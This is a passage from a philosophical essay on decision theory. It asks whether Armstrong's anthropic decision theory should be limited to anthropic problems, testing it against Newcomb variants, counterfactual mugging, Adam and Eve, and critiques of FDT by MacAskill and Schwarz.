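ADT gives no clear answer. On the 2017 account of its scope, the problem isn't anthropic and belongs to classical decision theory, so the player takes both boxes whether she uses CDT or EDT. She also takes both under the 2011 rule if the predictor is a psychologist, because she has no linked decision to consider. But if she could commit before he interviewed her, then under the clause about precommitments she would commit to taking only one box.

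The 2011 rule has a problem if the predictor runs her program without error. Suppose she is sure that she isn't the simulated player, and she sees a full box. If she updates on this, she treats the million as settled. Under the link, she must also choose as if she controlled the decision that put it there. To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to consider a world in which the box is full although the simulated player took both, and there is no such world. Armstrong's definitions don't specify whether she should set aside the observation or the link.

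The conflict disappears if she thinks she may be the simulation. To find out what she would do on seeing the million, the predictor has to show the simulated player a full box too, so seeing one doesn't tell her that the real box is full. An ADT agent can count both players' choices without contradiction, and she takes one box. A causal agent who cares about the real player's winnings also takes one box if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is the simulation, as she did with the closed box.

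### Paying after the coin has landed

One-boxers end up rich in the transparent-box problem, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a problem in which the agent gains nothing by paying. Omega, an honest being who can predict what she would do in any situation, tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails.

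Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. Nesov closes off the obvious ways for her to get something back. She will never meet Omega again, and the coin was bound to land the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that quantum mechanics might allow, so no other version of her is collecting the prize. She also had no opportunity to commit herself, because she first heard of the game when Omega told her the result.

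Under CDT and EDT she should keep the money, but under UDT she should pay. One of Nesov's readers defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had explained why she was getting nothing. The reader argued that she would then wish she were someone who pays on tails, and that anyone who wants to be that kind of person has to pay when tails comes up. Another reader answered that the coin has already landed, so paying now can't improve her chances.

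A third reader compared the case to a lottery with two tickets left, one of them worth $10,000. While you are out, a friend buys one for you with $100 of his own. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Several people felt they would owe him the $100. However, the friend spent money on your behalf, and you may want him to do you favours in future. Neither is true of Omega, so the feeling that you should repay the friend only weakly supports paying Omega.

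Readers also invented a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who wouldn't have paid Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once she has met Omega, but an updateless agent still chooses the policy that looked best beforehand, which depends on how likely she thought each being was. She also has to decide how far back "beforehand" goes. She never knew the rules without also knowing how the coin had landed, so the $4,950 is an expected value calculated from a state of knowledge she was never in.

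Anthropic decision theory seems to imply that the agent should refuse to pay. The result of a coin toss is ordinary evidence, so under the 2011 rule she updates on it, which leaves only worlds in which paying costs her $100. The clause about precommitments doesn't apply because she made none.

There is again an exception if Omega predicts by simulation. If the coin lands heads, Omega might run the agent's program and tell the simulated agent that it landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" then can't be sure that the coin landed tails. An ADT agent keeps heads and tails at even odds, counts both the simulated and the real choice, and pays. If Omega runs a simulation only with probability λ when the coin lands heads, she pays when ½λ × $10,000 exceeds ½ × $100, or when λ is above 1%.

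A symmetrical version of the game helps separate the effect of the link from the effect of updating. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent who would pay on either result always finishes $9,900 ahead, rather than with the nothing she would get by refusing. If Omega works out the other choice by running the agent's program, an ADT agent can link her choice with the simulated one and pay, even after updating on the coin, because she can still win the prize in her own world. In Nesov's game she has already ruled out the world with the prize, so a link makes no difference.

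### Agents who can bind themselves

Causal agents do well in all three problems if they can commit early enough. The table assumes that every prediction is correct and that, in the counterfactual mugging, Omega makes its prediction before tossing the coin. "The evidence" means the driver's answer, the sight of the boxes or the result of the toss, depending on the problem.

| | CDT, cannot bind herself | CDT, can bind herself before the prediction | CDT, can bind herself only after the prediction | EDT, can bind herself after the prediction but before the evidence |
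|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Left in the desert | Rescued | Left in the desert | Rescued |
| Transparent boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging (average) | $0 | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |

A causal agent binds herself only if doing so can still influence the prediction. An evidential agent will also do so after the prediction has been made, provided she hasn't yet seen the evidence, because binding herself is then a sign that the prediction was favourable. In Meacham's example, the predictor makes his forecast before the agent is born, so a causal agent in Newcomb's problem ends up with $1,000 however good she is at binding herself. An ADT agent would act like the causal agent if the predictor relied on a psychological profile. If he ran her program instead, she would act like the evidential agent, because the program's decision to bind itself would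 be linked with hers.

Philosophers disagree about whether these losses count against a theory. Meacham discusses a principle, suggested by the work of Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if only agents who can't bind themselves get it. In one of their examples, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each half the size of the one before. She will be expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any given slice makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up nine units of utility worse off than if she had refused every slice. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she could get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

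The principle would excuse EDT for recommending both transparent boxes, since an evidential agent who could bind herself in time would get the million. It would also excuse ADT for recommending against paying Omega, but it wouldn't excuse CDT when the forecast comes before the agent's birth. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. Without it, the loss in the counterfactual mugging counts against all three theories, to the extent that such losses count at all.

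Evidential agents can lose by updating even when nobody rewards them for a policy. In a case by Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A winning bet on the Yankees pays $1 and a losing one costs $2, while a winning bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a losing one costs $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win. If she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. The evidential agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $7 over the ten games.

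Always betting on the Yankees would gain $7, and an evidential agent who could bind herself beforehand would commit to doing so. Meacham says that a causal agent bets on the Yankees anyway because she ignores the announcement. But she should not always ignore it. If she is sure that she will bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should conclude that the Red Sox will win.

Meacham also tests whether a decision rule recommends itself, an idea taken from Brian Skyrms. A rule passes if its followers' strategies are among those it ranks highest in advance. Nobody should expect a rule to pass when the agent will forget something important or come to want different things. Neither is true of the person Omega asks for $100, who has a true belief about the coin and wants money as much as before. Yet if she had known how the game worked before Omega made its prediction, the 2011 rule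 would have favoured binding herself to pay, and once the coin lands tails it recommends refusing. CDT and EDT fail the test in the same way.

UDT passes, but only relative to the prior it starts from. Meacham imagines an agent who has known what the boxes contain since her beliefs first formed. She never thought that taking one box would make her rich, so if she is an evidential agent, she takes both even if she can bind herself to a choice. An updateless agent whose prior already included the contents would also have to take both.

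### Adam and Eve

Commitments can also have a drawback, because people may make them before they know who they are. This happens in Armstrong's treatment of the Adam and Eve case, which comes from Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001). In the original case, the first two humans know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because they were very unlikely to be the first two people if billions are going to exist, but certain to be if Eve doesn't conceive. Under the self-sampling assumption, an even chance of conception therefore falls to less than one in a billion.

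Bostrom also describes a lazy Adam who would rather not hunt. He and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, which ordinarily has a one in ten thousand chance. If having a child would lead to two billion people in all, the same reasoning raises the chance of a deer to about 99.999%. Bostrom accepts that the assumption gives Adam reason to expect the deer, but denies that this would give him any power over deer.

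In Armstrong's version, with the two £1 coupons described earlier, there is an even chance of 10²⁴ descendants. To a selfish person who doesn't yet know whether she is Adam, Eve or one of the descendants, the coupons are worth:

- No descendants: ½ × £1 = £0.50, since everyone who exists is Adam or Eve.
- Descendants: ½ × 2/(2 + 10²⁴) × £1, or about £10⁻²⁴.

The first is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10²⁴ (about 5 × 10²³) times as much as the second. Once Adam learns who he is, the ratio falls to one. How much he will pay therefore depends on whether there was a time when he didn't know who he was, and on whether he committed himself then. Armstrong distinguishes four scenarios.

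| Did they start out not knowing who they were? | Did they commit themselves? | Value of the "no descendants" coupon | Value of the "descendants" coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| Yes | No | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| Yes | Yes, before finding out | £0.50 | About £10⁻²⁴ |
| No | No, but they choose as if they had | £0.50 | About £10⁻²⁴ |

An onlooker watching Adam bet in the third scenario would suppose that he was almost certain to have no descendants, although Adam himself puts the chance at 50%. Armstrong finds this much less paradoxical than the original. Adam's commitment made sense when he didn't know who he was, and it "locked in" the effects of his uncertainty. Such a commitment can still serve him badly. If lazy Adam had made a similar one, he would stay in bed and wait for the deer, with a 99.99% chance that it wouldn't come, whereas without the commitment he would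 go hunting.

The odd odds also depend on what people value. If everyone cares about average welfare, Armstrong notes, Adam and Eve bet at these odds in all four scenarios, because £2 shared among two people raises the average far more than £2 shared among 10²⁴. If everyone cares about the total, the coupons are always equally valuable. For selfish people, the odds depend on which of two kinds of selfishness they have, a distinction Armstrong drew in 2017. Under one kind, a person thinks of herself as one particular individual among all who might exist. Her chance of existing and being Adam or Eve is 2/(2 + 10²⁴) whether or not there are descendants, so even in ignorance she values the coupons equally and has no odd odds to lock in.

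Armstrong isn't sure that people should stand by commitments they made before they knew who they were. He thinks they should if someone could profit from their change of mind. For example, a broker could buy the "descendants" coupon from everyone for almost nothing while they were ignorant, then sell it back to Adam and Eve for nearly 50p each. Without such a broker, he finds the case for consistency less obvious. The hitchhiker's promise doesn't raise this doubt, because she knew who she was when she made it.

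The fourth scenario is the closest to the counterfactual mugging, since in both the agent has to honour a commitment she never had the chance to make. Armstrong argues that honouring such commitments mainly helps people trade. Selfish agents who can't agree on how to divide goods can settle on the division they would all have wanted if none of them had known who they were, an idea he takes from John Rawls. This gives Adam and Eve a reason to honour the commitment only if they have someone to trade with. In the mugging, only the agent who pays on tails exists when Omega asks for the $100, although one could describe the case as a trade between her and the agent who would have won on heads.

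## Is the limit to anthropic problems principled?

Across the six cases, ADT's advice does not always change when an agent stops being unsure who she is. If it did, Armstrong's limit would be easy to defend. In the table, the counterfactual mugging represents the problems about promises and evidence, and Omega predicts without a simulation.

| Problem | Are there copies? | Is she unsure who she is? | Is the match exact? | CDT | ADT |
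|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty's coupon, bought for a cause | One person, who may wake twice | Yes | Yes | Pays up to £2/3 (thirder) or £1/2 (halfer) | Pays up to £2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Yes | Yes, unless the doors have numbers | Yes | Defects | Cooperates |
| Newcomb's problem with a psychologist | No | No | No, 99% | Two boxes | Two boxes, unless EDT is the fallback |
| Newcomb's problem with a simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | One box, if she cares what the real player wins | One box |
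| Group vote | No | No | Yes, if the deciders reason alike | Votes as she expects the others to | Nay or yea, depending on the reading |
| Counterfactual mugging | No | No | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |

The theories differ most clearly in the prisoner's dilemma, and they still differ if the copies can learn who they are from numbers on the doors.

A limit on ADT's scope is principled if it tracks a feature that ADT's own arguments depend on. An argument that works equally well on both sides of the limit gives no reason to stop there. ADT makes two separate changes to ordinary practice, leaving out anthropic probabilities and treating linked decisions as a single choice. A good reason to confine one of these changes to anthropic problems may not be a reason to confine the other.

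### Are the agents the same?

Armstrong thinks there is a strong case that his three principles are normative when the agents are strictly identical, but he doesn't say the same for agents that differ. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy supports a limit based on sameness, because the copy reaches her choice through the same reasoning as the player, while a psychologist predicting a player's choice in Newcomb's problem doesn't use that reasoning.

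Such a limit would differ from the limit to anthropic problems. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs the player's exact program and she is certain she isn't the simulation. She knows who she is, so under the 2017 theory she uses classical decision theory. But the simulation is a copy of her, just as one prisoner was a copy of the other, and the same argument for linking their choices applies.

Armstrong, too, presents ADT as extending his reasoning about identical Beauties to agents who differ but can still link their decisions. The coupon buyers who differed over trading could do this at most prices.

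### Is existence a special kind of evidence?

Armstrong's most direct reason for treating anthropic problems separately is that the usual arguments for assigning probabilities fail in them. Arguments from frequency can't settle whether halfers or thirders are right, and he argues that Dutch book arguments can't either without assumptions about how much the copies value one another. He also distrusts intuition here, because duplication, merging and amnesia were not standard situations in our evolutionary history.

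This argument applies well to Beauty's coupon but not to Newcomb's problem with a psychologist. Causal and evidential theorists can agree on how probable each combination of choice and forecast is. They disagree about how to use those probabilities, which is a different dispute from whether to count experiments or wakings. Armstrong can therefore abandon anthropic probabilities without taking a position on predictors.

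The group vote is hard to reconcile with the distinction, because Ann's 90% confidence in tails is ordinary and undisputed, yet acting on it still costs the charity money. The prisoner's dilemma is harder still to reconcile with it, because it involves no coin toss. Doubts about anthropic probability can't explain why copies should treat their decisions as one, so they can't explain why agents should do that only in anthropic problems.

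### Premises that all sides accept

ADT is meant to use only what all observers agree on. Armstrong lists the non-anthropic probabilities, Beauty's utility function, the fact that the copies are identical, and classical decision theory outside anthropic problems. This description is fair when Beauty serves a cause, because halfers and thirders can all work out on Sunday that buying below £2/3 is the best plan.

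Cooperation between selfish copies in the prisoner's dilemma depends on a further premise, the principle of irrelevant inside details. Armstrong acknowledges that a causal theorist could object to this principle because the idea of a linked decision seems to bring in EDT. Limiting ADT to problems it can solve from agreed premises would therefore exclude its most distinctive verdict, that these copies cooperate.

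A better argument for some limit, which Armstrong doesn't make, is that his principles can contradict each other when evidence arrives between the plan and the choice. He supports the principle of irrelevant outside details by imagining an offer to restore Beauty's memories of her life before the experiment for a price. She shouldn't pay, because how she came to face the choice doesn't matter.

Suppose we apply that principle, along with consistency over time, to Newcomb's transparent boxes. A player who could plan before the psychologist interviewed her would plan to take one box. A player who never had the chance to plan should do the same, because the missing opportunity is an outside detail. But someone whose boxes were filled at random by a passer-by could see the same money, and that person should obviously take both boxes. If how the money got there is also an outside detail, the principles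 imply that the player who couldn't plan should take one box and also that she should take two.

Beauty avoids this conflict when she buys the coupon because she learns nothing relevant between Sunday and waking. In the coloured rooms, though, her plan conflicts with her later evidence in much the same way. So this argument supports a limit to problems without such evidence, which would exclude some anthropic problems and include some others.

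### Modesty about predictors

A defender of the limit can reply that a theory doesn't have to extend as far as its arguments might. Some of the gains Armstrong claims for following ADT don't depend on any view about Newcomb's problem. For example, the self-indication assumption fails if the expected number of observers is infinite, but Armstrong says ADT still works in that case if the agents' utilities are bounded or they have only finitely many options.

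Predictors raise questions that copies don't. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) points out that a successful predictor might know very little. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor only checks where the player comes from. Or he may have painted the transparent box green because he knows it's the player's favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. Someone can be confident about Beauty and her copies without a theory of such predictors.

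The modest position is sound if ADT doesn't cover predictors. It is harder to defend if ADT prescribes classical decision theory for them, as Armstrong's list of agreed premises suggests. It is modest to say we don't know whether our reasons for cooperating with a copy apply to a predictor, but claiming that they don't, and that we should therefore use classical decision theory, requires an argument.

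### Replacing ADT with UDT or FDT

Supporters of the wider theories think the copy and the simulating predictor need the same explanation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents FDT as a single answer to the counterexamples to CDT and to EDT.

A reader of *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* proposed a classification that supports the case against Armstrong's limit. It puts the dilemma between copies on the same level as Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging, one level above the group vote and the absent-minded driver. On this classification, the limit separates problems that need the same method. Someone who has found her copy in the next room has already solved the part of the problem that a simulation presents.

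UDT also gives definite advice where ADT's definitions conflict. Under UDT, Beauty refuses the ticket in the coloured rooms and Ann votes nay. The drawback is that an updateless agent pays Omega after the coin has landed tails.

These advantages and disadvantages come from two extensions. Under the first, an agent can link her decision with any other instance of it, including one inside a predictor, and under the second, she stops updating on ordinary evidence when she chooses. An agent who accepted only the first could take only the closed box from a predictor who runs her program and still refuse Omega when no simulation is involved. The argument from consistency between copies and simulations supports only the first extension.

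A commenter on MacAskill's critique identified another problem with UDT. UDT ranks complete histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent, so it has difficulty with someone who cares only about herself and not about her copies. Armstrong's theory does include selfish agents, though he needs two definitions of selfishness to include them.

### Keeping CDT and changing the credences

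A causal theorist can say that agents with suitable beliefs about who they are don't need ADT or its successors. Ordinary thirder credences are enough for Beauty's bets, and a causal player who thinks she might be the simulation can have reason to take one box. Cooper and colleagues extend the method beyond exact copies, to cases where ADT's strict definitions are of little use.

In a second version of the dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora, a drug gives Dorothea a 20% chance of choosing at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that Theodora will cooperate on both of her wakings with that same probability. Dorothea's average payoff is then 2.1 + 0.8p, which is 2.9 if her policy is to cooperate and 2.1 if it is to defect.

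A causal agent with ordinary beliefs defects. No fixed number of simulated choices reproduces Theodora's behaviour exactly, but Cooper and colleagues show that a series of simulation models can approximate it ever more closely. The best policies in those models converge on the best policies in the real problem, and causal agents with generalised thirder credences can follow them. An ADT agent would have to prove a match or find a self-confirming linking, and Theodora's choices don't match Dorothea's reliably enough for a simple linking.

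These beliefs permit the best policy but still don't select it. Cooper and colleagues note that someone reasoning about simulations influences either her physical choice or the prediction, but never both. Under FDT, she counts both at once. The difference matters when copies have to coordinate, so ADT is still needed there even if every copy has ideal credences.

### Letting evidence decide

An evidential theorist has the simplest reply to Armstrong. She doesn't need to know whether the match comes from copying, simulation or an interview, and she can handle an imperfect match as easily as an exact one. Armstrong says that ADT resembles EDT more than CDT, although it has different foundations.

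The standard objection to EDT is that it advises against smoking in the gene case. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz doesn't think this refutes EDT. Although he is a causal theorist, he is convinced by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's argument that the medical cases would have to be highly unusual. In his blog series *Posts on: Decision Theory*, he reports that Ahmed accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems. Schwarz grants that neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong in those.

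EDT covers both copies and predictors, but it fares worse once the agent has seen some evidence. It recommends taking both transparent boxes, voting yea and buying the losing ticket in the coloured rooms. Greene concludes that the wealth of evidential agents in the original Newcomb problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise. Schwarz found that few of his one-boxing students were evidential theorists, since many agreed on reflection that their reasons for one-boxing also applied when the boxes were transparent.

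The 2011 version of ADT has little advantage here, because on its most direct reading it gives the same answers as EDT in the vote and the coloured rooms.

### What counts as running the same procedure?

MacAskill and Schwarz criticized FDT, but some of their objections also apply to ADT. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then flips the sign of the result. If the convention there is the opposite of ours, the two machines do the same calculation and write the answer differently. He thinks a predictor's simulation raises the same problem, so FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

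Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who replied to MacAskill's critique, accepts this is a serious challenge. But he thinks we need facts about computation anyway, to deal with uncertainty about who we are and to say which organisms are suffering. He also compares judgements about what a procedure's output would affect to a Bayesian's prior probabilities, which needn't be objective to be useful.

This objection threatens ADT less than FDT when the agents are physical duplicates, because two identical calculators run the same program on any interpretation that treats them alike. The 2017 definition also helps, because a linking restricts what two agents jointly do and needn't describe their programs. If one agent presses a button marked plus exactly when the other presses one marked minus, that regularity can serve as the linking. Simulations are harder for ADT, because both agents must believe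 a linking for it to confirm itself, and whether a pattern in the predictor's computer believes anything may depend on how we interpret the pattern. Armstrong's limit to anthropic problems doesn't remove this difficulty, since a player who may be a simulation is in an anthropic problem.

MacAskill also objects that small physical changes could reverse FDT's advice. He starts with a process, like the gene, that causes both a tendency to take one box and the presence of the money. He then adds an agent who inspects the process and puts the money in. FDT's followers would presumably switch from two boxes to one, although the new agent may hardly understand what he is doing. An ADT agent doesn't switch in this case, because someone who reads a gene isn't making her decision. But she would have to switch at some point if the process gradually became a full simulation of her.

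Demski answers that every theory has thresholds, and that a slight change in probability can also reverse CDT's advice. This reply works if the agent is unsure whether a simulation exists, since she can assign a probability to it, as with λ earlier. It works less well if MacAskill is right that no fact determines whether the process is a second instance of her decision.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) poses a similar challenge with four problems. In the first, a lesion affects people's desire to smoke. In the second, it affects the decision rule they use. The third is a Newcomb problem with one prediction for all participants, and the fourth is the standard version. Everyone seems to accept CDT's advice in the first, so a critic of CDT has to say at which problem they start to disagree with it. The paper argues that FDT should still recommend smoking in the second problem,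 because the decisions of other people who share your rule make no difference to you.

An ADT agent can give the same answer for the same reason. She can say that the disagreement arises wherever another instance of her decision determines what she receives, which might happen in the third or fourth problem. This answer is clear, but it depends on how the prediction is made, not on whether she knows who she is.

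### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, has a more technical complaint about the impossible outputs that an FDT agent has to imagine for her decision procedure. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. If FDT recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two lets her conclude that the closed box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. Schwarz also asks what she should hold fixed, such as whether changing the procedure's output in one problem also changes its output in others.

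Demski agrees that nobody has a full account of such suppositions, though he sees progress in work on uncertainty about logic. He thinks causal theorists face the same difficulty, because physics is mathematical. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that one can ask what would happen if the state of a physical system suddenly changed.

Armstrong's agents start from a less troublesome supposition: they ask what each would do if both believed their decisions were linked. But they then compare both cooperating with both defecting, and two deterministic programs can do only one of these. Schwarz suggests that an agent using FDT could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates, and this would suit ADT as well. The supposition is true of some possible agents and false of others, and it involves no mathematical impossibility. But this leaves open why she should evaluate her act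 by supposing something about the kind of agent she is.

### Does success measure rationality?

The other main dispute is about what it means for a theory to do well. In MacAskill's "Bomb" case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because a simulation indicated that the agent would choose Right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never meet another predictor.

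FDT recommends Left. People who follow that policy almost always find the box empty and save $100, so the policy is better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks this advice is plainly wrong. He proposes that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best outcome.

Demski compares this to a gambler who calls a good bet irrational after losing it. He judges a policy by its expected value on the prior that defines the problem, including how agents come to face it. MacAskill replies that priors can be out of date. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski agrees, because the best policy from the start was to choose whichever sandwich she turned out to prefer. His reply addresses the sandwich example, but not the view that the empty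 boxes in other cases no longer matter once the bomb is visible.

How much of a problem Bomb is for ADT depends on the simulation. If the agent is sure that she is real, then under the 2011 rule she updates on seeing the bomb and takes Right. But a commenter observed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated, and the problem becomes anthropic. An ADT agent who cares about the real person then compares the same two policies as an FDT agent and takes Left. MacAskill's principle about certainty doesn't rule out this choice, because she isn't certain that the bomb is real.

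Schwarz denies that FDT's followers clearly do better even by their own standard. Someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 does far better if she pays. FDT's followers do better only if we also count the times their reputation for refusing keeps blackmailers away. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average in a population, but he would rather compare theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how people came to face them.

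Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. MacAskill adds that the most useful theory to follow depends on the agent's surroundings, and that he would want his child to follow a different theory in a world that burned FDT's followers at the stake. He prefers to use CDT to evaluate characters and acts separately, so the best character to have may be one that cooperates even when defecting is the right act.

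Greene defends judging decision theories by their success, comparing them to medicines, whose effects we discover by experiment. He cites Thomas Schelling's game in which two people win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Choosing at random would win half the time, but most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling thought it was rational to follow the best rule available, whatever its justification.

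Recent work hasn't settled which experiment to use to compare decision theories. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) measures a theory's performance by imposing it on a whole population, and argues that a new "personal decision theory" is optimal by that measure under certain assumptions. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, any such measure favours a theory that makes both cooperate. A causal theorist will object that she is choosing for herself, not for a population. *When to take one box, when to take two*, by contrast, concludes that in its own concrete version of Newcomb's problem, if one-boxers' riches count against CDT, they count equally against FDT.

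Armstrong's practical defence of ADT also depends on its success, so he can't avoid this dispute. His position is fairly strong in the copies' dilemma, where two ADT agents get $3 each and two causal agents get $1 each. An ADT agent who meets a causal one defects and also gets $1, so she never does worse than a causal agent would in her place. Yet if we hold the other player's choice fixed, as Schwarz would, defecting always pays more.

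### Objections inside the limit

ADT recommends cooperating with a selfish twin, which Schwarz calls "insane". He proposes changing what agents want instead. A causal agent who cares about her twin as much as herself can cooperate, just as the copies who valued their combined winnings did. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have produced such concern.

That is a plausible account of why people cooperate, but it doesn't replace ADT. Concern for others removes conflicts of interest, and the ten voters already want the same thing. Causal voters who expect the others to vote yea still have no reason to switch to nay. Copies who care about each other can also get stuck at the worse option in a coordination game.

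Another of Schwarz's examples may cause ADT more trouble. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he prefers a miserable life to never having existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz objects that the man already exists, so having children only makes his life worse.

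Now suppose that father and son both follow ADT and their decisions are linked. Let a childless life be worth 10 to the son, a life with children 4, and never existing 0. If he uses the fact that he exists, having no children is better by 6. But ADT uses probabilities that leave out the agent's own existence, so he compares a world in which both men have children with one in which neither does, and having children is better by 4. Armstrong might reply that the father's choice is ordinary evidence and the son should update on it. But the son knows about that choice because he exists, and ADT's definitions don't specify which description of the evidence he should use.
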